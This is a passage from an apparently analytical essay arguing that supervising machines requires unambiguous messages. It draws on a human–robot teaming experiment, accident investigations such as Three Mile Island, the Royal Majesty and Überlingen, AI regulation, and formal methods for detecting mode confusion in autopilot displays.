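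Each participant did the task twice. In one round, the robot and the participant each had four victims to rescue and hardly depended on each other. In the other, they shared all eight, and the robot needed help because it could neither carry critically injured adults nor tell boys from girls. The researchers paused each round twice to ask eight questions about the robot, such as where it was and what it was doing, which tested participants' situation awareness. At the end, participants filled in a questionnaire on how well they felt they understood the robot.

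| Version | Felt understanding (mean rank) | Correct answers, work divided | Correct answers, work shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 32.7 | 18% | 56% |
| Transparent | 73.8 | 42% | 59% |
| Adaptive | 89.7 | 44% | 69% |
| Explainable | 93.7 | 47% | 71% |

All three communicating versions of the robot scored significantly higher than the silent one on felt understanding. The explainable version ranked above the transparent one, but not significantly. Participants also trusted all three more than the silent robot, but adding explanations did not measurably increase trust further or raise workload.

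With only 18 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The analysis of understanding also seems to include every score twice, which would make differences look more certain than they are. The four published mean ranks average 72.5, as they would with 144 scores, but each of the 72 participants filled in the questionnaire only once. The gap between the silent and transparent versions is large enough to remain significant after a correction. The gap between the transparent and explainable versions was not significant even with the doubled scores, and a correction would further weaken the evidence for it.

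Explanations did better on some other measures. When the work was shared, only the explainable version of the robot produced significantly better situation awareness than the silent one. Participants who received explanations, whether every time or only once, were more willing to let the robot rescue victims they had found than participants with the silent robot were. Verhagen and colleagues suspect that one message was responsible, in which the robot said it was moving to an area to pick up a particular victim. They count the part about picking up the victim as an explanation, but for a supervisor it would be a statement of intention. Part of the benefit they credit to explanations may therefore come from saying clearly what the robot was about to do.

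The version of the robot had no significant effect on the team's performance, but the number of messages participants sent predicted it. When the work was shared, each extra message from the human was associated with a performance score about 0.7 percentage points higher. This is a correlation, and good players may have had more to report. Still, the finding concerns communication from human to machine, which research on explainability tends to neglect.

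RescueBot was an unsupervised, equal teammate. Most participants were between 25 and 34 and had a master's degree. Participants sent messages by pressing buttons with fixed meanings, and the robot wrote in short standard sentences, which left little room for misreading. The experiment therefore tests how much a robot should tell people, but provides little evidence about what happens when people misunderstand the robot.

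### Whether operators need explanations

Later research gives explanations a somewhat larger role under certain conditions. In *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 104 empirical studies of human–AI teams published between January 2015 and August 2025. They found that people often prefer a system that does not explain itself continuously, and that explanations helped most when prompted by something specific, such as low confidence or a risky action. In one 2021 experiment, concise explanations improved novices' performance but slowed experts down.

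In a 2025 emergency response experiment included in the review, teams in which the humans and the AI shared one continuously updated view of the work performed better and reported more trust than teams whose information was kept separate. They did so without elaborate explanations, which fits the RescueBot result that disclosure accounts for much of the benefit.

The review cannot show how much explanations add to disclosure, because it treats "explainability and transparency" as a single category, the main subject of 13 of the studies. Kargarnovin and colleagues also did not grade the studies for quality, since the designs were too different to compare on one scale, so their conclusions are best read as recurring patterns.

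Wood, a philosopher, is more sceptical about explanations for the people who operate military systems. A short explanation may leave out the factor that the machine got wrong, and a long one takes more time than combat allows and may require an engineer's training to understand. Explanations could even do harm by suggesting that anyone with general training can safely operate any system that provides them. Wood thinks they are mainly useful to designers and to engineers who investigate unwanted behaviour. An operator needs to be able to predict when the system will work and when it won't, an ability that comes from training closely with that system. Wood compares this to how soldiers work with animals in combat.

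Wood supports the argument with reasoning and examples, not trials with operators, and the result for novices is evidence against a very strong version of it. Familiarity is also hard to pass on, so a relief supervisor may need a reason for the drone's behaviour that her experienced colleague doesn't. But Wood is probably right about decisions made in seconds, where a clear statement of what the system is about to do seems more useful than an account of its reasoning.

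### Broader views of explanation

Some researchers would reject a sharp contrast between explaining and communicating. Keenan and Sokol treat explainability as a two-way process in which the person's questions and reactions shape each further explanation, and they complain that technical work has mostly neglected this dialogue. Leue and colleagues likewise describe explaining as a social process in which information passes back and forth until the person's need is met. Proposals for "two-way intelligibility" go further and require the person and the machine each to make sense of the other's explanations.

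On such a view, explainability already includes a good deal of communication. Keenan and Sokol require only that the recipient can accept or reject new information with sufficient confidence in the situation, not that they understand it perfectly. That is close to what a supervisor needs. However, the person's side of these dialogues consists mainly of questions and cues that steer the explanation, rather than orders that steer the machine. A system could be very good at answering "Why did you turn left?" and still misinterpret "Turn left after the bridge". If "explainability" were extended to cover orders too, a buyer could no longer tell from a certificate of explainability which of the two abilities a system has.

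The sociologist Elena Esposito (2021) raises a different challenge in *Transparency versus explanation*. She thinks that a good explanation may need to be ambiguous. People explain their decisions, she points out, without revealing their thought processes, let alone the activity of their neurons. They reformulate the decision so that it makes sense to the listener. She argues that machines could do the same and adapt each explanation to the person who asks, even if their inner workings remain incomprehensible.

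A reformulation that a separate program produces after the machine's decision may misdescribe how the machine reached it. Keenan and Sokol warn that such explanations often come with no guarantee of correctness. Leue and colleagues would not accept them as explanations unless they could be proved correct.

Esposito draws on law to argue for ambiguity, objecting that machine-made legal arguments explain too much and too precisely. Judges apply fixed texts to circumstances that are never quite the same, so they have to interpret the texts, and they must give reasons for their decisions. A losing party can contest a decision by showing that the law or the judge's reasons allow another reasonable interpretation. If a machine presents its decision as a series of formal steps, the party can look for a formal error but has no interpretation to challenge.

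This argument works for reasons but not for orders. When a court orders someone to pay 500 euros by the first of June, both parties need to read the order the same way, even if they dispute the grounds for it. The same distinction applies to a drone's messages. "Returning to base now" should have only one reading, because the supervisor has seconds to object. The drone's reasons for classifying a shape in the water as a jacket can stay open to argument at an inquiry, where people have months to examine them.

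## The argument that supervision requires it

The general argument for unambiguous communication applies to every message between supervisor and machine, not only urgent announcements such as "Returning to base now". It has four premises.

1. While the machine is working, the supervisor controls it only through messages.
2. The right intervention depends on the machine's state and on what it is about to do.
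3. If a message allows readings that call for different interventions, some interventions will be wrong.
4. Explanations often come too late or answer another question, so they cannot repair this.

Therefore, supervision needs unambiguous messages where errors are costly.

"Intervention" has to include leaving the machine alone, since a person who does nothing while a machine goes wrong has also made the wrong choice. The main evidence for the third premise comes from official investigations of accidents involving automation much simpler than a search drone.

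### Control through messages

The first premise is hardest to dispute when the machine is far away. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the United Nations disarmament research institute, describes the interface as the physical link between operators and machine. If an uncrewed system is out of sight, its operators can see or hear it only through the interface, and they must also use the interface to order it to stop.

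One objection is that people can set limits in advance instead of staying in contact. According to Puscas, diplomats discussing autonomous weapons distinguish limits on the weapon itself (such as the types of target), limits on where it operates, and interaction during use. Only interaction needs a live channel. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that the usual idea of human control assumes a machine with little autonomy and a person who micromanages it. It favors mission command, a doctrine dating back to the Prussian army, in which the commander states the purpose, the desired outcome and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to proceed. This could suit military robots, whose radio links are often slow or intermittent.

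The objection shows that the first premise is slightly too strong. A drone with fuel for twenty minutes can't stray far, however it interprets its orders, and evacuating an area reduces the harm a misreading can do. But a search boundary, a minimum height or a list of permitted targets is an order, and a machine can misread it like any other. Misreading one of these may be worse than misreading a live order, because there might be nobody in contact to notice the mistake.

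Hepworth and colleagues accept much of this. The Australian doctrine they quote requires a "clear and concise" statement of the commander's intent, and they count monitoring among the functions of mission command. Setting limits in advance therefore reduces the number of messages but makes each one more important. This is one reason some designers write mission orders in a form that software can check before launch.

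### Safe defaults

The second premise doesn't hold for every machine. If a factory robot stops safely whenever someone presses a button, that person doesn't need to know what the robot was about to do. The supervisor of such a machine can manage with few messages, as long as the order to stop is clear and she can tell when to give it.

Many machines have no action that is safe in every state. Stopping a drone's motors in mid-air is worse than most of the faults that might prompt it, and two converging aircraft may still collide if both follow the rule "when in doubt, climb". A default that the machine applies by itself can also hide the fault that triggered it, as happened on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*.

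### One signal for two states

The third premise is close to simple arithmetic. As with the order "HOLD", a receiver who always assumes the more likely of two readings is wrong whenever the other is true, and skill in reading the message can't change that. If one mistake is much worse than the other, a supervisor may do better to guard against the unlikely state, but then she will be wrong more often.

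On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to reduce pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open. A light on the control panel went out when the control system sent the valve the command to close, whether or not the valve had moved. The operators took the dark light to mean that the valve was closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours before someone shut a second valve on the same line, and about half the reactor core melted.

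The light would have been dark whether the valve was closed or stuck open, so the operators needed other evidence to know which it was. The pipe behind the valve was hot, a sign that the valve was open, but the valve had been leaking before the accident, so a high temperature there seemed normal. The presidential commission under John Kemeny, which reported in October 1979, also criticised the operators' training and procedures.

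The *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable from the GPS antenna began to fail about 52 minutes into the voyage, and the receiver lost the satellite signal. It switched automatically to dead reckoning, which estimated the ship's position from speed and compass heading without correcting for wind and current. The following night the ship ran aground on a shoal about ten miles east of Nantucket, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

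The receiver sent its positions to the autopilot under the same identifier whether they came from satellites or from dead reckoning. During dead reckoning it also set a data bit to "invalid", but the autopilot's makers had not programmed their system to check that bit, because they expected a failed GPS to send blank or frozen positions. Each manufacturer had a workable convention, but the two didn't match, so the map on the officers' main console looked the same before and after the failure. In Lewis's signalling game this would be pooling, where the sender uses one signal for two states.

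### Messages that nobody notices

The receiver's own small screen, in the chart room behind the console, did show the difference. After a series of chirps lasting one second in total, it displayed "SOL" and "DR", meaning that it had no satellite solution and was using dead reckoning. The officers knew what these signs meant and read coordinates off that screen every hour to plot on a chart, but they missed the signs for about 33 hours. (The NTSB's figure of more than 34 hours seems to count from departure.)

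This suggests that inattention may matter more than wording. The two signs were clear to anyone who read them, and the NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on automation first in its probable cause statement. A sentence in plain English might not have helped if it had been just as small and in the same place.

However, an officer could spend most of a watch at the main console, where even close attention to the display would not have revealed the failure. The NTSB also criticised the one-second alarm and the installer's failure to connect a louder one. If an alarm can go unheard, silence is ambiguous too. On this bridge, it could mean that the GPS was working or that it had failed the day before. A message therefore has to be both noticeable and clear.

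The ship also had several backups that could have revealed the mistake. One alarm compared the GPS position with the autopilot's dead-reckoning estimate, but after the failure both figures came from the same compass and speed sensors, so they agreed. A separate radio navigation receiver showed the correct position when the ship ran aground, but the officers had not systematically compared its position with the GPS position during the voyage. The depth alarm was set to 0 metres. At the usual setting of 3 metres, it might have warned them up to 40 minutes before the grounding.

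Backups probably keep most misreadings from causing harm, but they have to be independent of the original fault, and someone has to act on them. Dead reckoning was a backup, and it kept the ship steering so smoothly that nobody suspected a fault. Bainbridge had warned of this problem and recommended that automatic systems fail obviously.

### One number for two orders

An order to a machine can go wrong in a similar way. On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 was approaching Strasbourg in cloud. The captain had told his co-pilot they would descend at 3.3 degrees. The autopilot panel used one knob and one window for two kinds of descent order. In flight path angle mode, the pilots would set 3.3 for 3.3 degrees, but in vertical speed mode, the window showed 3,300 feet per minute as 33.

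The aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute, about four times the intended rate of roughly 800, and hit a mountain 58 seconds after it began its descent. The crash killed 87 of the 96 people on board.

The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) describes two explanations as "quite probable". In one, the pilots believed the autopilot was in angle mode, but they had forgotten to switch it or had pressed an identical button near the knob. In the other, they knew it was in vertical speed mode but out of habit dialled in the number from the briefing.

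Only the first possibility would be mode confusion. Either way, the number in the window would have looked right. The numerals were three times as large as the letters that indicated the mode, and the investigators thought people were likely to confuse 33 with 3.3. They could not exclude a fault in the panel but considered it very improbable.

If either of the main explanations is correct, the order had only one possible reading for the autopilot, which was not the intended one. The case then resembles the one in which a pilot heard "two four zero zero" as an order to descend to 400 feet, except that the receiver was a machine.

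Inattention played a part here too. The vertical speed indicator must have turned amber about 40 seconds before the impact. The pilots were busy lining up with the runway and preparing the aircraft for landing, and both were new to the A320, with 162 and 61 hours on it. The captain noticed that the speed was rising and used the airbrakes, but apparently didn't ask why.

Ambiguous communication between people had added to the workload. The controller told the crew they were "number one" for an approach to runway 05, which could have meant either a direct approach or the full procedure. The crew had been planning a different approach and changed their plan late.

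A ground proximity warning system would have given the crew one more chance. It can prompt a climb even when nobody knows which mode the autopilot is in, so it works as a safe default. French rules did not require one, and Air Inter had chosen not to fit it because it produced many false alarms, according to Flight International. An alarm that often sounds when there is no danger is an ambiguous message, and here that ambiguity left the crew without a backup.

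### Two clear orders that conflict

Late on 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both while also guiding another flight from a second screen.

The controller noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Just as he finished speaking, the collision-avoidance system (TCAS) in the Tupolev called out "climb, climb", and the one in the Boeing "descend, descend". The Boeing's crew obeyed. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the system was calling for a climb, but the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his order. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the first TCAS orders, and all 71 people on board died.

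The orders "climb" and "descend" are each clear, but the Tupolev's crew did not know for certain which had priority, and their operations manual gave conflicting guidance. According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, the manual prohibited manoeuvres contrary to a TCAS order. But it also described the response to that order as a recommendation, and it called air traffic control the main condition of collision avoidance.

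The BFU counted incomplete and partly contradictory rules on TCAS among the causes of the accident. The rules in force affect how an order is understood, so designers and regulators can't establish that it is unambiguous by examining it alone. They also need to consider what other orders may arrive at the same time.

One solution is a fixed order of priority. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports the position of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, that TCAS orders take precedence over everything except basic dangers such as hitting the ground. Such a rule would have required the Tupolev's crew to climb. If the controller had known of the TCAS order, he could also have used the rule to predict what they would do. The Boeing's crew reported their descent as soon as the radio frequency was free, 23 seconds after the order,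 but the controller was busy with the other flight and did not hear them.

The accident also illustrates the objection that a clear message may be false. Nineteen seconds before the collision, the controller told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was at their two o'clock, ahead and to the right, when it was at their ten o'clock, ahead and to the left. The message had only one reading, and the instructor looked in the wrong part of the sky because of it. On the *Royal Majesty*, the second officer told the master that he had seen a navigation buoy when he had not, and the master took this as confirmation that the ship was on course.

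These cases show that clarity is not enough for safety, but the argument claims only that supervision needs it. A clear false message can do more harm than a vague one if it stops people looking for other evidence, but it is also easier to check. The Tupolev's copilot could see that "two o'clock" was wrong and, with only nine seconds left, answered "here, on the left". A report of "traffic nearby" would have given him nothing to correct.

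### What accident reports cannot prove

The third premise is only that some interventions will be wrong, so one good example is enough to support it. Three Mile Island is probably the clearest of the four examples, because the light gave the same signal for two states and the operators acted on the wrong one. The conclusion needs more support, because whether the benefits of clearer messages outweigh their drawbacks depends on how often ambiguous ones cause harm, and investigators mainly see the cases that ended badly.

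The Air Inter investigation gives a rare hint about misreadings that did not end in a crash. Reports of earlier incidents suggested that pilots made this kind of mode error, and failed to notice it for some time, about once in 100,000 flying hours. A320s had flown some 1.4 million hours by the end of 1992, which would mean around fourteen such errors. If one of them caused the Strasbourg crash, crews or backups caught nearly all the rest. The estimate is very rough because many crews never reported their mistakes, but it supports the objection that backups catch most misreadings. It also suggests why an ambiguous display can stay in service for years without anyone treating it as urgent.

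A report also usually cannot show that a clearer message would have prevented the accident. The French investigators wrote that they were "totally unable to demonstrate a cause and effect relationship" between the panel's layout and the crash. No recorder had stored what the panel displayed. They also explained that they had made some recommendations on points they could not prove, because they wanted doubt to count in favour of safety. That policy is sensible for preventing accidents, but it makes a recommendation to change a display weak evidence that the display caused the accident.

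Every one of these accidents also had other causes. The controller at Zurich was alone because a colleague had gone to rest, a practice management had tolerated for years. A visual conflict warning on his screen was also unavailable that night. If he had kept the aircraft the required distance apart, TCAS would not have issued any order.

Despite these gaps, the case for a clearer display can be strong when the change is easy to make. Showing "3300" instead of "33" is a minor burden compared with even a small chance of another crash. Flight International reports that Airbus has since changed the autopilot interface, although a court acquitted the company's former chief engineer of charges over the design. Formal analysis can also help designers find inputs that mean different things in different modes before they cause an accident.

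### Whether explanations could have helped

The fourth premise fits the two air accidents well. TCAS is designed on the assumption that pilots will start to react within five seconds of an order, and within two and a half seconds of a strengthened order. The BFU warned that stopping to clarify the situation with the controller would defeat the purpose of the system. The A320 crew had less than a minute. They had missed that the aircraft was descending at 3,300 feet per minute, so an account of how the autopilot held that rate would have answered the wrong question.

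The operators at Three Mile Island and the officers on the *Royal Majesty* had hours to respond. Training that explained what the valve light measured could have taught the operators not to rely on it. An officer who asked how the GPS was calculating the ship's position could have learned that it was using dead reckoning, but the officers had no reason to ask because everything looked normal. A more accurate premise would be that explanations come too late, answer a different question, or are never given because nobody thinks to ask for them.

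A system could volunteer an explanation when something changes, and Kargarnovin and colleagues found that explanations helped most when something specific prompted them. But the system would first have to detect the change and make sure people noticed the announcement, and "satellite signal lost, position estimated" would have been enough for the officers to act. Adding more explanation also carries a risk. Puscas warns that displays meant to make AI systems explainable introduce complexities that can weaken human control.

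### What the law requires of interfaces

Two legal texts turn parts of this argument into requirements. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers interfaces for high-risk AI systems mainly in Articles 13 and 14. These duties were originally due to begin in August 2026 for most such systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

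The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Hepworth and colleagues quote its definition of an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The directive does not overlap with the AI Act, which exempts military systems.

| | AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Directive 3000.09 (2023) |
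|---|---|---|
| Who must be able to understand the system | The organisations that use it and the people who oversee it | Trained operators |
| What the machine must convey | Output that people can interpret correctly, and enough for them to monitor the system and detect anomalies | Feedback on the system's status, through a readily understandable interface |
| What the person must be able to do | Disregard or override the output, and stop the system safely | Activate and deactivate functions by clear procedures |
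| Written material | Instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct and clear | Clear procedures and training for operators |

Neither text explicitly requires messages to be unambiguous. The AI Act applies the word "clear" to the instructions, which people read before using the system, and not to the messages they receive during operation. Article 14 comes closer, since overseers must interpret the output correctly and therefore need output that allows them to. It also requires that they be able to stay aware of automation bias.

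The *Royal Majesty* is a useful test of such wording, although neither law would have applied to it. The tiny "DR" on the receiver gave feedback on the system's status, and trained officers understood it, so it would arguably satisfy the directive. The display would be harder to defend under Article 14, which requires that people can detect anomalies, but a manufacturer could reply that the officers could have detected this one and didn't look. Neither law specifies how noticeable a warning must be.

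Both texts also concentrate on what people learn from the machine and on their power to stop it, and much less on whether the machine correctly interprets any other order. The directive goes further by requiring weapons to complete their engagements within limits of time and place consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators, and otherwise to end the engagement or seek further input. That would catch many failures, but not a misread order like Air Inter's "33", because software that has misread its limits can stay within the wrong ones and never detect a reason to seek input.

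## Showing which mode the machine is in

Mode confusion occurs when the supervisor believes the machine is in one mode but it is actually in another. Because the mode determines how the machine interprets inputs and what it does next, the supervisor may then give the wrong order or expect the wrong action. A display that names the mode can help, but designers have to decide which states need their own names. An airliner's autopilot has far more internal states than anyone could follow, so any usable display groups many of them under one label. If it groups the wrong states together, the supervisor can read the label correctly and still expect the wrong action.

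### Pilots who lost track

Most research on the problem comes from aviation. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) studied how airline pilots work with the flight management system, the computer that automates much of a flight. They examined pilots' experiences with the system in service, then ran an experiment on how well pilots understood and kept track of it. They found that training and routine flying made pilots proficient at the standard tasks, but even pilots with considerable experience had trouble following the system's status and behaviour in certain situations and had gaps in their understanding of how its functions fit together. This suggests that more flying hours alone may not solve the problem. Sarter and Woods partly blamed opaque interfaces.

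Mode confusion can happen quickly, as one case from a NASA study shows. Twenty-two airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators, and five of the resulting scenarios involved an aircraft straying from its assigned altitude. Rushby (2002) retells one of them in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*.

A captain had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. He dialled in that altitude, which armed "altitude capture", a function that ends the climb at the chosen height. Just above 4,000 feet, the autopilot began to level off and disarmed capture as part of the manoeuvre. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned a wheel to climb faster. A few seconds earlier, this would only have changed the rate of climb, but now it cancelled the levelling manoeuvre. With capture disarmed, nothing would stop the aircraft at 5,000 feet.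 As it passed that height, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He pressed the autopilot's altitude-hold button, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet, where another aircraft might have been flying.

The captain's explanation was wrong, because capture had armed and the autopilot had later disarmed it. The only sign of the disarming was that one window on the panel went from "ALT" to blank.

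### One label for two modes

A simpler, imaginary autopilot has the same kind of fault. It has three modes: climbing with capture armed, climbing with capture unarmed, and level flight. A button arms and disarms capture during a climb. The display reads "CLIMB" in both climbing modes and "LEVEL" in level flight. At the target altitude, the autopilot levels off if capture is armed and keeps climbing if it is not.

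Suppose the supervisor has learned that a climb ends at the target altitude. While she is looking elsewhere, a colleague presses the capture button.

| Event | Machine | Display | What she expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Climbing, capture armed | CLIMB | A climb that ends at the target |
| Colleague presses the button | Climbing, capture unarmed | CLIMB | A climb that ends at the target |
| Aircraft reaches the target | Still climbing | CLIMB | Level flight |

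The mismatch begins when she presses the button, but she cannot notice it until the aircraft flies through the target altitude, because everything she sees before then fits her expectations.

Different training would not help. If she learned that the aircraft keeps climbing past the target, she would be wrong whenever capture was armed. If she learned that either could happen, she would never be wrong, but she could not tell from the display whether to intervene. "CLIMB" is ambiguous for someone who has to decide whether to stop the climb, although it is unambiguous for someone who only needs to know whether the aircraft is climbing.

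The display can solve the problem with one extra label, keeping "CLIMB" for the armed mode and showing "CLIMB, NO LIMIT" for the unarmed one. Pressing the button then changes the label, and each label corresponds to only one outcome at the target altitude.

### Running the machine and the beliefs together

With three modes, a designer can find the fault by reasoning it through. For larger machines, researchers have turned the same reasoning into a procedure a computer can carry out. In *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, Heymann and Degani describe the interaction in terms of the machine, the task, the display, and the user model, which is what a manual or training course teaches about the machine. They write both the machine and the user model as state machines, which are lists of states with rules for which event leads from one to another.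 The task divides the machine's states into classes that the supervisor has to tell apart, such as "climbing" and "level". She must always be able to tell which class the machine is in and which it is about to enter.

The display is a function Π that maps each machine event α to what the user sees, which may be the event itself, a label it shares with several other events, or nothing, written ε. The computer runs the state machines for the machine and the user model side by side. When an event α takes the machine from state q to q′, the user model moves from p to p′ according to its own rule for Π(α), or stays in p if Π(α) = ε. Starting from the initial pair of states, the computer tries every event in every pair (q, p) it can reach and looks for faults.

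An error state is a pair in which the machine is in one class and the user model indicates another. The table above ends in an error state, because the machine is climbing and the supervisor expects level flight. In a blocking state, the machine can make a change that the display shows but the user model has no rule for. This would happen if the autopilot displayed "CAPTURE" just before levelling off and the manual never mentioned the word. *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) reports that Degani and Heymann also search for augmenting states, in which the supervisor's information includes a change that the machine cannot make. For example, a manual might say that the aircraft will start climbing again as soon as the supervisor dials in a higher target, when it actually waits for her to press another button.

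With the extra label, the search in the climb example reaches only three pairs, one for each mode, and the user model matches the machine in all three.

### Finding the simplest correct display

Displaying every state would avoid every fault, but nobody could use such a display, so Heymann and Degani also give a method for finding the smallest display that is still correct. In this method, two states can share a label if they are compatible, meaning that they belong to the same class and that any sequence of events possible from both leads to the same class. The supervisor will then never need to know which of the two the machine was in.

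To find compatible pairs of states, the computer lists every pair and crosses out those whose members belong to different classes. It then crosses out any pair from which a single event leads to a pair already crossed out, and repeats this step until nothing changes. The remaining pairs are compatible. The computer combines them into the largest possible groups, then picks a set of groups that covers all the states without including any unnecessary groups. Each group in the set gets a label.

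In the climb example, the method crosses out both pairs that include level flight in its first step. The pair of climbing modes remains, but when the aircraft reaches the target, one mode leads to level flight and the other to a continued climb, so the second step crosses out that pair too. No two modes can share a label, which confirms that three labels are the minimum.

Heymann and Degani's main example is a vehicle gearbox with three speeds that the driver selects with a lever. Within each speed, the gearbox shifts automatically between torque modes, of which there are eight in total. The driver needs to know only the speed. But pushing the lever up from the low speed selects medium if the gearbox is in the first or second torque mode, and high if it is in the third. A display that shows only "LOW", "MEDIUM" or "HIGH" therefore has the same fault as "CLIMB", because the driver can't tell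 from "LOW" which speed the push will select.

Splitting "LOW" into two labels, one for each outcome, can still mislead the driver. Heymann and Degani checked a design of this kind, which changes to the second label at an automatic up-shift, and found an error state after two events. The gearbox shifts up once, from the first torque mode to the second, and the display changes to the label indicating that a push of the lever will give high speed. The driver then pushes the lever and gets medium. Of the 28 pairs of states, the method leaves four compatible, which gives five labels: one for each of the three low torque modes, one for medium and one for high.

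The third "LOW" label is necessary because Heymann and Degani require that the driver can predict each later speed from the current label and the events that follow. A lamp wired directly to the third torque mode would seem to need one fewer label, provided the driver looked at it before every shift. The smallest correct display therefore depends on how often the designer can expect people to look at it.

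Heymann and Degani concede that the method's displays may not be intuitive. In another of their examples, the method reduces a nine-state machine to five labels, but some states fall under two labels, so the label shown in those states depends on how the machine got there. A supervisor could predict such a machine and still find it hard to describe to a technician. The method may also produce more than one display that cannot be simplified further, and Heymann and Degani treat the choice between them as a human factors or engineering decision.

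### The MD-88 autopilot in a model checker

Rushby used a similar comparison to examine the simulator case. He used a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach and reports any that break a stated rule. He reduced the autopilot to two variables: how it was controlling climb or descent, which could take four values, and whether capture was armed. A third variable represented the pilot's belief about whether the climb had a limit. He assumed, without interviewing pilots, that they used a plausible rule of thumb: capture stays on until the aircraft reaches the chosen altitude or the pilot turns it off.

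The rule for the model checker was that

the pilot believes there is a limit = capture is armed, or the autopilot is levelling off.

The two sides of the rule should always be both true or both false. The program took 0.24 seconds on a late-1990s desktop computer to find a sequence that breaks this rule. In that sequence, which had also surprised the captain, the pilot arms capture, the aircraft nears the altitude, and the pilot selects a new rate of climb.

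Two other researchers, Leveson and Palmer, had already found the fault by examining a formal description of the autopilot by hand. They proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft was holding its new altitude. When Rushby put this repair into his model, the program found that if the pilot told the aircraft to hold its current height partway through the climb, the autopilot would disarm capture, which the pilot would not expect. He changed that part back, and the program found that pressing the capture button while the aircraft was levelling off would disarm capture but not stop the levelling. He then made the button inert during that phase, and the search found no mismatch. The final model had only seven states, yet three people who knew what they were looking for had missed such interactions, which is a good argument for letting a machine do the search.

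Rushby also added a forgetful pilot, whose belief about capture could flip at any moment, and a light that was on whenever capture was armed. If the pilot checked the light before each action, no action led to a surprise. The belief could still be wrong between actions, but Rushby considered this harmless.

This last result assumes that the pilot reads the light and acts in a single step, which the simulator case calls into question. The real panel already had something like this light, the window that went blank, but the captain turned the wheel a tenth of a second later, too soon for anyone to read it and react. In Rushby's model, a pilot who made the same sequence of inputs with the original autopilot logic would have avoided the surprise by looking at the light. A better label might have helped the captain afterwards, since he had about fifteen seconds before the aircraft reached 5,000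 feet. But changing the logic is the safer repair, because it keeps the limit in force even when the pilot acts at the wrong moment.

Rushby writes that he has no idea whether his model matches the real autopilot, and that he meant only to explain the approach. The model's match with the simulator case suggests that it captures the relevant part of the autopilot, but an airline could not rely on the later findings without checking them against the aircraft.

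### What counts as mode confusion

Bredereke and Lankenau complained that researchers had studied mode confusion for over a decade without defining it rigorously. Their definition starts from the principle that "the user must not be surprised". The machine must not do anything that the supervisor's mental model rules out, and it must do what the supervisor expects based on that model. For example, someone who has dialled a number expects a ringing tone or a busy tone. Either tone is acceptable, but silence or an incoming call would be a surprise.

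To make this precise, they use a mathematical language for describing processes by the events an observer can see. A trace is a sequence of events that a process can perform. A failure is a pair (s, X), which means that after the trace s the process may refuse all the events in the set X. A process P refines a process S if

traces(P) ⊆ traces(S) and failures(P) ⊆ failures(S).

Mode confusion occurs if the machine, P, does not refine the supervisor's mental model, S. In the climb example, the unarmed machine can reach the target and then refuse to level off. The mental model does not include this failure, so P does not refine S.

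Bredereke and Lankenau add two qualifications. They compare only the aspects that matter for safety, so a surprising but harmless detail does not count. They also compare the machine as the person perceives it, since people miss signals and always notice events with some delay. They likewise filter the mental model through what the person believes about their own senses. For example, someone who knows that a noisy engine drowns out the alarm will not assume that silence means all is well.

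On this account, a mode is a set of possible future behaviours. Climbing with capture armed and climbing with it unarmed are therefore different modes, even though the aircraft moves the same way until it reaches the target.

Refinement works in one direction only, whereas other researchers who used model checkers had required the machine and the mental model to be equivalent. A supervisor who knows that "CLIMB" could mean either mode therefore has no mode confusion under Bredereke and Lankenau's definition, because her mental model allows whatever the aircraft does. But she still doesn't know whether to intervene. A test for mode confusion alone could thus pass the original "CLIMB" display if the manual explained that the label was ambiguous. Heymann and Degani's test would fail the display because it requires the supervisor to know which class comes next. Their standard is more useful for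 supervision. Bredereke and Lankenau partly make up for the gap by recommending that designers avoid such open choices, since people who have to keep several possibilities in mind soon lose track.

Their definition also leads to a classification by cause, which helps to determine when a new label is the right remedy.

| Cause | In the climb example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong knowledge of the machine | The manual says every climb ends at the target | Rigorous documentation and training based on it |
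| Wrong simplification | She knows about capture but leaves it out of account as unimportant | Marking clearly which functions affect safety |
| Missed observation | The label changes and she doesn't notice | Checking that people can perceive each signal and do become aware of it |
| Faulty processing | She sees the change and later forgets it | Fewer possibilities to keep track of |

The officers of the *Royal Majesty*, who overlooked the label "DR" for a day and a half, made the third kind of mistake. Another label of the same size would not have helped them.

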